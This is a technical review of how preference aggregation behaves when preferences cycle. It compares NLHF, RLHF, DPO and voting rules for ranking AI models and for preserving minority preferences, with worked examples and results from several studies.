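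Raising α and τ together can make training settle without changing its resting point. The resting point depends on (1 − α)τ, the overall penalty, so different values of α and τ can give the same one. With λ at 1, for example, setting α to 0 and τ to 0.05 gives the same resting point as setting α to 0.9 and τ to 0.5. The left side of the condition is 3.7 for the first pair and 0.85 for the second, so only the second settles when it starts nearby. Following the current policy closely is safe if each round changes the policy only a little.

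Chen and colleagues experimented with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses on several attributes. They took four responses per prompt, picked a random attribute for each pair and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This produced 118 tables with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with a strongly consistent ranking. As with the UltraFeedback datasets, mixing attributes can create cycles that are absent from majority preferences, so the 118 tables don't measure how common cycles are.

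The researchers then applied the update formula 3,000 times to each table, without training a language model. In one cyclic table with α at 0.45, the policy converged when λ/τ was 0.4 but oscillated when it was 8. Across all 118 cyclic tables, the average size of the oscillations grew with both α and λ/τ, although it varied widely between tables. In the tables with a consistent ranking, higher values made the policy concentrate on the top response. The tests confirm that the formula's behaviour extends beyond perfectly symmetric cycles, but they don't establish that a deployed model would oscillate visibly.

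Chen and colleagues reach similar conclusions about direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains without a separate reward model. DPO uses τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons. If the policy can take any form, the result is the same as RLHF's.

### Guarantees about average satisfaction

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) established the earlier distortion bounds of at most about η/2 for NLHF and at least about η for RLHF. Here η again measures how reliably annotators choose the response they like better, and neither method has a penalty. Halpern and colleagues add that RLHF's distortion grows no faster than η². DPO has the same solution as RLHF when the policy is unrestricted, so RLHF's bounds also apply to DPO.

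The difference in distortion is larger when training penalises a policy for moving away from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy close to that model, so it should be compared with the most satisfying policy that stays equally close. By this standard, NLHF still has a distortion bound of about η/2, whatever the reference model and the weight of the penalty. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with η or have no upper limit, depending on how the developer samples the comparison pairs.

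The standard is lenient when the reference model is poor. If the reference almost never gives the response that people like best, no policy close to it will give that response often, so NLHF can meet its bound while leaving most people dissatisfied. The bound also applies only to the exact equilibrium, so it does not cover a policy that is still oscillating or has had only three rounds of training.

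## Ranking AI systems when comparisons cycle

The same problem arises when people rank finished models. The alternatives are now AI systems, and the voters may be users, tasks, performance metrics or other AI systems acting as judges. On LMArena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, compare two models' responses and pick the better one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such sites rank models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each AI model instead of each response.

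Elo ratings, which come from chess, rest on the same assumption in different units. A model rated r_i is predicted to beat one rated r_j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

### Three specialists on one scale

Suppose three models each excel at a different task, and all users agree about which model does each task best:

| Task | Share of prompts | Ranking, best to worst |
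|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | Coder, Writer, Translator |
| Writing | 35% | Writer, Translator, Coder |
| Translation | 25% | Translator, Coder, Writer |

Coder wins 65% of its comparisons with Writer, Writer wins 75% against Translator, and Translator wins 60% against Coder. These results form a cycle even though users agree with each other on every prompt.

If every pair meets equally often, the fitted Elo ratings are about 1,023 for Writer, 1,012 for Coder and 965 for Translator. Only the differences between ratings matter. Under these ratings, Writer should beat Coder 52% of the time, but it wins 35%. The ratings also place Coder above Translator, even though Translator beats Coder.

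The order also depends on how often the site compares each pair. If it shows Coder against Writer twice as often as either of the other pairs, Coder leads Writer by about 35 points, even though no win rate has changed. Uneven matching only makes some ratings less precise when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, but in a cycle it can change which system ranks first.

In a perfectly symmetric cycle, such as rock, paper, scissors, Elo ratings are all equal, just as fitted rewards are. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that the ratings leave out which model beats which. Each of the three models reliably beats one rival and loses to the other, but their equal ratings make them look interchangeable.

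### Four reports of the same results

Now add an older model, Legacy, that comes last on every task. The results could appear in several forms:

| Report | Result | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Writer, Coder, Translator, Legacy | Average success against this pool of models |
| Ranked pairs | Coder, Writer, Translator, Legacy | The order left after discarding the weakest majority in the cycle |
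| Smith-set tiers | {Coder, Writer, Translator}, then {Legacy} | Which models lose to every model in a higher tier |
| Maximal lottery | Coder 50%, Translator 30%, Writer 20% | A mixture that no model beats on average |

Both rankings suggest a clearer order than the results support, and they disagree about the winner. The tiers are correct but don't help choose among the top three. The lottery's percentages are easy to mistake for quality ratings, but Writer has the smallest share despite having the highest Elo rating, because the shares depend on how the models do against one another.

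None of the four reports includes the tasks, which are the most useful information here. Coder is the best choice for someone who wants a model for coding. A service that handles all three tasks can send each prompt to the specialist for its task, which gives users the response they like best every time. The lottery makes sense only if nobody knows what the next prompt will be about. A cycle between models can therefore be a sign that the results should be split by task.

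### Tasks as voters

Voting-as-Evaluation, proposed by Lanctot and colleagues, ranks the systems on each task and combines the rankings with a voting rule. This avoids the need to put game scores, running times and accuracy figures on a common scale, but it discards the size of the differences between systems.

One study applied nine voting rules to eight game-playing programs tested on 54 Atari games. The programs finished in a different order on every game, but all nine rules ranked Rainbow first. The rules disagreed only about where to place A3C, which came anywhere from second to fifth.

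Another method sorts models into levels by computing the maximal lottery, removing every model with positive probability, and repeating the process on the rest. The levels show which parts of the ranking are clear. On AgentBench, a test of 25 language models on eight tasks, each of the first six levels contained a single model, starting with GPT-4. At the seventh level, the lottery gave 56% to one model and 43% to another.

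These tests show that voting rules are practical for evaluation. But Rainbow and GPT-4 were both Condorcet winners, so the tests reveal little about how well the rules resolve a cycle among the top systems.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, keep numerical ratings but fit them differently. In Bradley–Terry fitting, the penalty for contradicting a vote grows without limit as the ratings move further apart. Their method gives a vote for a over b the penalty

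1 / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/s))

where θ_a and θ_b are the ratings and s is a constant. The penalty is close to 0 when the ratings clearly agree with the vote and close to 1 when they clearly contradict it. The total is therefore a smoothed count of contradicted votes, which is what Kemeny's rule minimises.

This change guarantees that a Condorcet winner receives the highest rating allowed. Against any given opponent, raising the winner's rating reduces the penalty for each vote in its favour by as much as it increases the penalty for each vote against it. Since more votes favour the winner in every pairing, a higher rating always lowers the total penalty. Elo does not guarantee this, and the paper's counterexample has the same pattern as the earlier five-labeler case.

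If s is small, the method ranks the three specialists in the order Coder, Writer, Translator, because this order contradicts only the smallest majority. The result is still a single ranking that doesn't show the cycle.

The total penalty can have several local minima, so the usual fitting procedure may miss the lowest. The method was tested on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. When there was a Condorcet winner, the method found it in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 options, but in only 56% of cases with more. In simulated tournaments with 20 players, it came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the pairs had never played each other.

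The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 human players. The researchers fitted rankings to most of the games and used them to predict the order of finish in the rest. Soft Condorcet Optimization put about 8.1 of the 21 pairs of players in each game in the wrong order, compared with 8.3 for Elo and for Copeland's rule, and 10.5 for random guessing. The improvement is small, and 8.1 was the lowest error the method reached on the test games before further fitting made its predictions worse. Its main advantage is that it can handle this many players, while ranked pairs and maximal lotteries could not. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) has since used the method to combine rankings of 16 candidates from as many as 360 games.

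### Metrics as voters

Cycles can also come from an evaluator's choice of metrics. *Beyond Arrow* gives an example from the formal logic questions in MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and answers. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by only 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes, and few users would agree that these differences outweigh GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy, as they do under majority rule.

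The researchers found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but they counted a subject if any three of the 22 models formed a cycle under any three of the six metrics. That allows up to 30,800 chances to find a cycle in each subject, so the result doesn't show that a typical comparison contains one.

A second analysis is more informative. It used 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, which gave 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subject. Majority comparisons produced a consistent ranking in 93.7% of them, against 66.6% for random rankings of the same size. The choice of metrics made a large difference:

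| Three metrics used | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

The ranking in the second row is consistent largely because the efficiency measure has little effect on it, so the consistency is less reassuring than it looks. The accuracy measures differ mainly in how strictly the model's answer must match the correct one, so two of them usually agree and outvote the efficiency measure.

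*Beyond Arrow* tests three conditions, any of which is enough to rule out a cycle. The first two require an odd number of metrics:

- Single-peakedness: the same condition as in Black's theorem, with metrics in place of people.
- Group separability: any group of three or more models splits into two parts, and each metric ranks one part entirely above the other, though metrics may differ about which part is better.
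- Near-consensus: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

At least one condition held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics. A ranking can be consistent without meeting any of these conditions, so an evaluator can also check the majorities directly.

### AI judges

Developers often replace human voters with a language model, which is cheaper. AlpacaEval, for example, uses a judge model to compare each system's responses with those of one fixed baseline. This works well only if the judge is consistent, since systems that are never compared directly are ranked by their results against the baseline.

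Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption with two judges and 20 systems. The judges saw each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when it judged three systems of clearly different quality, and on 8.5% when the three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions, regardless of how much the systems differed in quality. Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance.

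Part of the cause is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. It affected more than 96% of the instructions that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order of the responses made no difference. These may resemble the cycles that Chawla and colleagues attribute to several orderings within one model. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of inconsistent preferences.

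The inconsistencies mostly cancelled out over many instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, no three systems formed a cycle in their overall win rates. The choice of baseline still affected the rankings. When each of the 20 systems served as the baseline in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every system with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The method suits their data because the overall results had no cycles, but it would hide any that did occur. Both judges date from 2023, so the rates may not apply to newer judges.

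### Cycles between whole models

Other studies also suggest that cycles are less common between whole models than between individual responses. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight language models played Werewolf, a game of bluffing and deduction. Cycles appeared only when the researchers used some of the games, not in the full results. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) treated 45 ways of scoring the same financial task as voters ranking four models, and again found a Condorcet winner and no cycle.

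In human votes from Chatbot Arena, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in the sample, although the models did not form a complete order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examined 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with an average of 2.5% expected by chance. This suggests a small cyclic component, but the votes covered only 74 of the 496 possible pairs.

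### Equilibrium ratings for groups and contexts

When one model beats all the others, the maximal lottery gives it 100% of the probability, which hides any disagreement between groups of users. Khalaf and colleagues found this on LMArena, where the lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro even though users writing in different languages often preferred different models. For the five most disputed pairs, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about which model was better 42% to 47% of the time.

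An alternative, the robust lottery, maximises the result in whichever group does worst. On LMArena it spread its probability over four models. The lowest group win rate rose, while win rates fell modestly in the groups that had done best. One of the four models beats every other model overall, so the Smith set contains only that model. The robust lottery also gives probability to the other three, so it is not Smith-consistent. An evaluator who wants to protect every group may have to give up Smith consistency.

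*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate lottery over models for each prompt. Its method, NashEval, treats the models with positive probability as the winners for that prompt. Cycles that arise because models are good at different kinds of prompts disappear when each prompt is evaluated separately, so any cycle that remains comes from disagreement between the judges. Most prompts have votes on only a few models, so NashEval predicts the missing comparisons. It also corrects for bias in which comparisons the data include.

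NashEval was tested on ten language models with 8,742 prompts, and on five driving programs in 256 settings. In each case, three judges with consistent preferences supplied the votes. One measure was how often the judges would prefer an opponent's choice to NashEval's if the opponent knew their true preferences. Another was the F1 score, which measures how well the predicted winners match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

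| Method | Opponent preferred, language models | F1 | Opponent preferred, driving | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 69% | 0.30 | 53% | 0.71 |
| Best Bradley–Terry model using context | 70% | 0.27 | 55% | 0.53 |
| One lottery for all contexts | 71% | 0.25 | 55% | 0.51 |

A perfect lottery would limit the opponent to 50%. NashEval was clearly better than the simpler methods at finding the winners among driving programs, but for language models it was barely better and usually got the set of winners wrong. In a direct comparison on the language-model prompts, another Bradley–Terry model beat it by 0.014.

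### Duplicates and oversized tiers

Developers often release several versions of a model, and these can distort a leaderboard just as near-duplicate responses distort a reward model. If Coder's developer adds an identical copy, the original and the copy share first place in the Elo ranking, ahead of Writer. Because Writer now has a second opponent that beats it 65% of the time, its average win rate among the specialists falls from 55% to about 48%, while Coder's falls only from 52.5% to about 51.7%.

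Duplicates can also make Elo predictions less accurate when there is no cycle. Lanctot and colleagues consider three systems where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With one copy of B, fitted Elo ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies, the prediction falls to about 63%.

Maximal lotteries and ranked pairs protect against duplicate models, but not against duplicate tasks, because tasks are the voters. Suppose coding, writing and translation have one vote each, so the three specialists form a symmetric cycle. Adding two more coding tests makes Coder the Condorcet winner. This is appropriate if coding matters three times as much as each of the other tasks, but not if the tests were added only because they were easy to obtain.

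Nash averaging, an earlier method, ignores duplicate tasks by letting an imaginary opponent choose the tasks hardest for the systems. Lanctot and colleagues found that this discards most of the evidence. On the Atari data, only four of the 54 games affected the result. On AgentBench, a web-shopping task received 86.5% of the weight, and GPT-3.5 tied with GPT-4 for first place. Lanctot and colleagues prefer to let evaluators set the task weights.

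The top tier can also be too large to be useful. Suppose eight models have a clear order, except that the eighth beats the first. This could happen if the eighth is fast and brief, the first is slow and wordy, and speed and length each count as a vote. The Smith set then contains all eight models, while the uncovered set contains only the first, second and eighth. If all the margins are equal, the maximal lottery gives each of these three a probability of one third, so the eighth model gets as much weight as the first despite losing to six of its seven rivals.

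### When a tier is enough

A tier is enough to decide which models to drop, which to try on one's own tasks, or which to offer users as alternatives. It is also enough when price, privacy or speed will settle the choice. *Beyond Arrow* recommends publishing a full ranking only if the majorities are consistent. Otherwise, it recommends looking for a model that beats all the others and, if there is none, reporting the Smith set and the conflicts within it.

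The researchers tried this on 80 datasets, comparing seven machine-learning methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. The majorities gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a single winner without a full ranking on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the Smith set excluded at least one method.

Some decisions need a single model, such as choosing the default in an app, the version to release or the judge for an automatic evaluation. The evaluator then has to add a criterion and should state it. *Beyond Arrow* suggests picking the most accurate member of the Smith set if accuracy is the main goal, while Ma and colleagues suggest scoring the equilibrium winners by their usefulness for the task. If no such criterion applies, the ranked pairs method can choose a winner using the pairwise margins, if there are enough votes to measure them.

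Even a decision that needs one winner rarely needs a complete ranking, which is also less reliable than the choice of winner. *Beyond Arrow* repeatedly resampled the MMLU questions. In cases where the original ranking was consistent, the same model came first in 87% of the samples, but the whole order stayed the same in only 76%.

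## Whether diverse preferences survive aggregation

Liu and colleagues warn that a model that gives only one response, however popular, can suppress minority preferences, especially on questions of opinion. They present Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), whose solution without a penalty is the maximal lottery, as a way to preserve those preferences because it can leave several options open. Shi and colleagues claim more broadly that Smith-consistent methods automatically preserve the diversity of human preferences.

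Both claims go further than the theorem behind them. The theorem shows that the solution gives probability to more than one response when there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, but not that these responses appeal to different people.

A Smith-consistent method can still return only one response. Ranked pairs is Smith-consistent, and it picks y1 every time in the basic-income example. The result by Shi and colleagues applies to solutions of their games, where mixing responses is needed to avoid losing to an opponent. Mixing also depends on cycles, not on how much people disagree, so even a 51 to 49 split over two responses produces no mixing.

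### Four meanings of diversity

The word "diversity" can refer to at least four different requirements. The maximal lottery for the basic-income example, which gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 44%, 20% and 36%, meets the first two:

| Meaning | Requirement | Lottery in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Several responses | More than one response has positive probability | Met |
| A response for each group | Every group's favourite has positive probability | Met |
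| Proportion to support | Each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first | Not met: y2 gets 20%, but 32% rank it first |
| Preference matching | The ratio of any two responses' probabilities equals the ratio of the people who prefer each | Impossible |

A single-winner rule meets none of the four here. The Smith set doesn't guarantee any of them either, because it leaves the probabilities open.

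Xiao and colleagues prove that a preference-matching distribution exists only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The preferences in the example do not follow it, so no scores can reproduce their probabilities and preference matching is impossible. Without ties, Bradley–Terry preferences always have a Condorcet winner, so preference matching and the mixing theorem never apply to the same prompt.

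Proportion to support and preference matching agree when there are two responses, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y. Both requirements give X 60% and Y 40%. If we add a copy of Y that people like exactly as much as the original, proportion to support still gives X 60%, because 60% of people rank it first, and the two copies share the other 40%. Preference matching requires a ratio of 60 to 40 between X and each copy, so X falls to 43% and the copies together rise to 57%. These probabilities match people's pairwise preferences, but the minority's answer now gets most of the probability.

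### Two minorities of 40%

The case of X and Y is a counterexample to the broad claim. If 60% prefer X to Y, the Smith set is {X}, and every Smith-consistent rule gives X all the probability, so the other 40% never see the response they prefer.

The same thing can happen when the lottery does mix responses. Suppose 60% of people support one view, which the model can express in three wordings, x1, x2 and x3. The other 40% prefer a different view, Y:

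| Share | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 20% | x1, x2, x3, Y |
| 20% | x2, x3, x1, Y |
| 20% | x3, x1, x2, Y |
| 20% | Y, x1, x2, x3 |
| 20% | Y, x3, x2, x1 |

Supporters of Y split evenly over every pair of wordings, so the other 60% decide each comparison. Overall, 60% prefer x1 to x2, 60% prefer x2 to x3 and 60% prefer x3 to x1. Each wording also beats Y by 60% to 40%. The Smith set is therefore {x1, x2, x3}, and the maximal lottery gives each wording a probability of one third.

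The model now gives three different responses, as the theorem guarantees, but they all express the same view. Y gets nothing, although it is the first choice of 40% of people, twice as many as any single wording of that view has. If slightly more than 10% of people switched from preferring x3 over x1 to preferring x1 over x3, x1 would be the Condorcet winner. The model would then give only that wording, and Y would still get nothing.

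The example is artificially neat, but language models often restate one answer in many ways, as Halpern and colleagues note. Counting distinct responses is therefore a poor measure of how many views a model represents.

### In defence of the lottery

One reply is that majority rule may be the right standard. If 60% of people prefer X and a model matches this proportion, it gives a randomly chosen user the response they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving X would do so 60% of the time. Proportional rules also give some probability to responses that most people have good reason to reject. If 2% of annotators ranked y5 first, a model that matched first choices would give y5, with its hint that poorer people are lazy, in one conversation out of fifty. A falsehood that more annotators ranked first would appear more often. Smith-consistent rules exclude responses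 like these as long as a majority recognises the problem.

In a three-way cycle, the lottery doesn't arbitrarily exclude any of the three responses. This is a good argument for the lottery over a single winner, but the lottery doesn't help a minority that loses every comparison.

The claim that Smith-consistent methods "automatically" preserve diversity is too strong. Shi and colleagues qualify it in the body of their paper, saying that a Smith-consistent method can preserve diversity "at least partially", which is correct. They also treat preference matching as a stricter form of diversity and acknowledge that NLHF doesn't achieve it.

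### Preference collapse

RLHF can lose diversity even when its reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If 60% of people prefer X to Y, a Bradley–Terry model assigns X a reward about 0.41 higher than Y's. Probabilities proportional to e^r would reproduce the 60:40 split, but RLHF instead multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/τ), where τ is the penalty weight. If the starting model is equally likely to choose X or Y and τ is 0.1, the trained model chooses X about 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this preference collapse.

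Setting τ to 1 would restore the split only if the starting model gave X and Y equal probability. If it gave X 90% of the time, the trained model would give X 93% of the time. A 2024 method called preference-matching RLHF fixes the problem by changing the penalty. The simplest version replaces the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for randomness, and maximises

Σ π(y) (r(y) − log π(y))

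The best policy is then exactly proportional to e^r, whatever the starting model.

This guarantee assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, which it isn't in the basic-income example. Applying the method to the fitted rewards gives about 23% to y1, 31% to y2, 35% to y3 and 12% to y4. The smallest group's favourite, y3, gets the highest probability, and y4 gets 12% even though everybody prefers y3 to it.

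### Why a game cannot match preferences in general

NLHF maximises a worst-case win rate instead of a reward, but changing the game's payoffs can't achieve preference matching if the game is Smith-consistent. The solution of such a game always gives the Condorcet winner, and Bradley–Terry preferences without ties always have one. Shi and colleagues prove that games that aren't Smith-consistent can't achieve preference matching either if their payoffs have to be learnable.

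Their theorem starts from a target distribution p that gives positive probability to each of n responses. The developer wants a game whose only solution is p, but doesn't know p in advance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons reveal the ratio between any two of its probabilities. The theorem therefore makes two assumptions about the payoffs:

- When both players name the same response, the payoff is a constant C, which doesn't depend on p or n.
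- When the policy names response i and the opponent names a different response j, the payoff is f(p_i/p_j), where f is a smooth function that also doesn't depend on p or n.

No such game has p as its only solution for every possible p.

The proof first shows that if p is the only solution, it must earn the same average payoff against every response the opponent could name. This has to remain true for other targets too, including one that moves a little probability between two responses. Comparing the payoffs before and after such a move shows that f must have the form f(x) = a/x + b, where a and b are constants. The average payoff against response j is then

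b + (C + (n − 1)a − b) p_j

which is the same for every j only if b = C + (n − 1)a. If a is not zero, the payoffs depend on n, which the assumptions forbid. If a is zero, all payoffs are equal and every distribution solves the game.

A suitable game does exist if the developer knows n, the number of possible responses. For two responses X and Y with a 60:40 target, the policy receives 1 when both players choose the same response, −2/3 when it chooses X against Y, and −3/2 when it chooses Y against X. Choosing X 60% of the time then earns zero on average against either response, and any other mixture does worse against one of them. With more responses, the payoff for a match must rise to n − 1. For a language model, n would be the number of all texts it could produce, which is enormous and unknown.

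The theorem covers only games without a penalty, so it doesn't contradict the result for preference-matching RLHF. Shi and colleagues leave open whether payoffs that are continuous but not smooth could work. They also note that researchers haven't settled what the target should be when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Matching groups instead of pairs

Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching as a target for those cases. They divide people into subgroups whose preferences each follow the Bradley–Terry model, find the matching distribution for each subgroup, and average these distributions, weighted by subgroup size. Such a division always exists if a single person can count as a subgroup. In the basic-income example, averaging over groups A, B and C gives 40% for y1, 32% for y2 and 28% for y3. RLHF does not generally produce this distribution.

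Xiao and colleagues' claim that every valid division gives the same result requires a stricter condition than agreement with pairwise shares. In the earlier case with X, Y and a copy of Y, the whole population fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives X 43%. Dividing the same people into supporters of X and supporters of Y gives X 60%. The conflict disappears if each subgroup's full rankings must follow the Luce model, because a response's matching probability is then its share of first choices. Under this condition, group preference matching is the same as random dictatorship. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' suggestion to approximate the target by counting how often people rank each response first.

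But comparisons of pairs don't always reveal first choices. Suppose that 80% of people in the example with three wordings are instead split equally among the three cyclic orders of the wordings, and put Y third of the four responses. The other 20% are split equally among the three reverse orders and put Y second. Every pairwise majority is still 60%, in the same direction as before, but nobody ranks Y first. A developer who sees only pairwise data therefore cannot tell whether 40% of people rank Y first or nobody does.

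Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to represent groups as well as this limit allows. Their method, population-proportional alignment, finds an upper bound on the share of people who could rank each response first. This bound is the response's lowest preference probability against any alternative:

u(y) = min P(y ≻ y′)

where the minimum is over all other responses y′. If only 28% of people prefer y3 to y2, then at most 28% can have y3 as their favourite. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to its bound.

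In the basic-income example, the bounds are 40% for y1, 32% for y2, 28% for y3 and zero for y4 and y5. They add up to 100%, so they must equal the true shares, and the method recovers the shares of all three groups without data on who belongs to which. In the example with three wordings, all four bounds are 40%, so each response gets 25%. Supporters of Y get less than their 40%, but much more than the lottery gives them.

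| Method | y1, y2, y3, y4 | X and Y | Y against three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF without a penalty | 44%, 20%, 36%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0% |
| Preference-matching RLHF | 23%, 31%, 35%, 12% | 60%, 40% | 18% |
| First-choice shares | 40%, 32%, 28%, 0% | 60%, 40% | 40% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 40%, 32%, 28%, 0% | 60%, 40% | 25% |

Near-duplicates can still dilute a minority's share. If the 60% view came in ten wordings that split people evenly, each would have a bound of 50%, and Y would get only about 7%. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share.

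They also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fraction of its proportional share and always select a Condorcet winner. In the example of X and Y, a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner must choose X for certain, which leaves 40% of people with nothing. Developers can choose a compromise by making each response's probability proportional to its bound multiplied by e^(βu). When β is zero, the probabilities are proportional to the bounds. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest bound, which is the minimax winner. In the basic-income example, setting β to 10 gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 64%, 23% and 13%.

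The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Group A cannot raise the probability of its favourite, y1, above 40%, but it can raise that of its second choice, y2, from 32% to 56% by falsely ranking y2 above y1. If its members value y1 at 1 and y3 at 0, they gain from this when they value y2 at more than about 0.75, compared with 0.55 under the maximal lottery.

### A test with real rankings

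Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film-rating dataset. In each of 50 trials, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from these rankings and trained each method on them. They measured how often people would prefer the policy's film to a randomly chosen one. They also compared each film's probability with the share of people who ranked it first, and reported the lowest ratio:

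| Method | Preferred to a random film | Lowest ratio of probability to support |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Population-proportional, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Population-proportional, largest β | 77.8% | 0 |

With β at zero, every film received at least 49% of its proportional probability, but the win rate fell by about 18 percentage points. On average, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite film by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF, and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with β at 1.

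These results confirm the trade-off with real human preferences and show how much information pairwise comparisons lose. The upper bounds on first-choice share averaged 18.9%, almost four times the true average, which must be 5% for 20 films.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. When 1,000 simulated people had favourites among ten colours, the lowest ratio was 0.09 for the proportional method and approximately zero for direct preference optimization (DPO). The proportional method's responses beat the original model's 62% of the time, and DPO's did so 86% of the time. For a larger set of prompts, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences of groups who wanted different styles or levels of expertise. The lowest ratio for style was 0.50 with the proportional method and 0.38 with DPO, but for expertise it was only 0.14 and 0.13. Neither test used human judgements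 of language model responses, so the film data remain the better evidence about real disagreement.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach keeps several reward models instead of averaging everyone's preferences into one. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes how to learn such an ensemble without knowing which annotator gave which answer. The ensemble must be pairwise calibrated, meaning that for any two responses, the share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who do. Each reward model then produces its own policy.

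Each reward model ranks the responses consistently, but several together can reproduce a cycle, just as a group of consistent people can. In the basic-income example, three reward models with weights of 40%, 32% and 28% reproduce the whole table. For y1, y2 and y3, no other weights are possible, because the majorities in the cycle are as large as consistent preferences allow.

Shapira and colleagues report that small ensembles can be approximately calibrated and that developers can remove extreme reward models without losing calibration. In their experiments, ensembles matched annotators' preference frequencies better than a single reward model did. However, calibration relies on the same pairwise data as the other methods. In the example with three wordings, a perfectly calibrated ensemble could consist entirely of reward models that rank Y second or third. If each policy gave only its highest-scoring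 response, none would give Y. To be confident that the ensemble represents actual groups, a developer would need at least some full rankings or first choices from the same people.

### Small sets that a majority cannot improve on

An ensemble can supply several responses to show together, but a developer must still decide how many are enough. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proposed one standard in 2011, the Condorcet winning set, as social choice theorists use the term. A set qualifies if, for each response outside it, fewer than half of people prefer that response to every member of the set. In the basic-income example, {y1, y2} qualifies because only group C, with 28%, prefers y3 or y4 to both members.

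However many responses there are, some Condorcet winning set contains at most five of them. Elkind and colleagues found cases where two are not enough. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues proved in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) that six always are, and Song, Nguyen and Lin reduced this to five in *A few good choices* (2025). Five was still the best general bound in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (September 2026). The smallest number that always works is therefore three, four or five. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) shows that four are enough if people and responses are points on a plane and everybody prefers nearer responses.

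Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short proof of the bound of five. Take any distribution D over the options, and measure how highly a person ranks an option by the probability that they prefer it to a random draw from D. The proof then has three steps:

1. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, some distribution D exists for which at most a share 1 − t of people rank any given option above t. This step uses a fixed-point theorem.
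2. Draw k options from this D. For each person, the chance that all k draws fall too low to rule out options at or below t is at most t^k. Some set of k options must therefore fail for at most a share t^k of people.
3. Anyone else who prefers an outside option to the whole set must rank that option above t. By the first step, at most 1 − t of people do.

The share who prefer any particular outside option to the whole set is therefore at most 1 − t + t^k. With five options and t at about 0.67, this is 46.5%, which is under half. With four options, the formula's minimum is about 53%, so this proof cannot reduce the bound to four.

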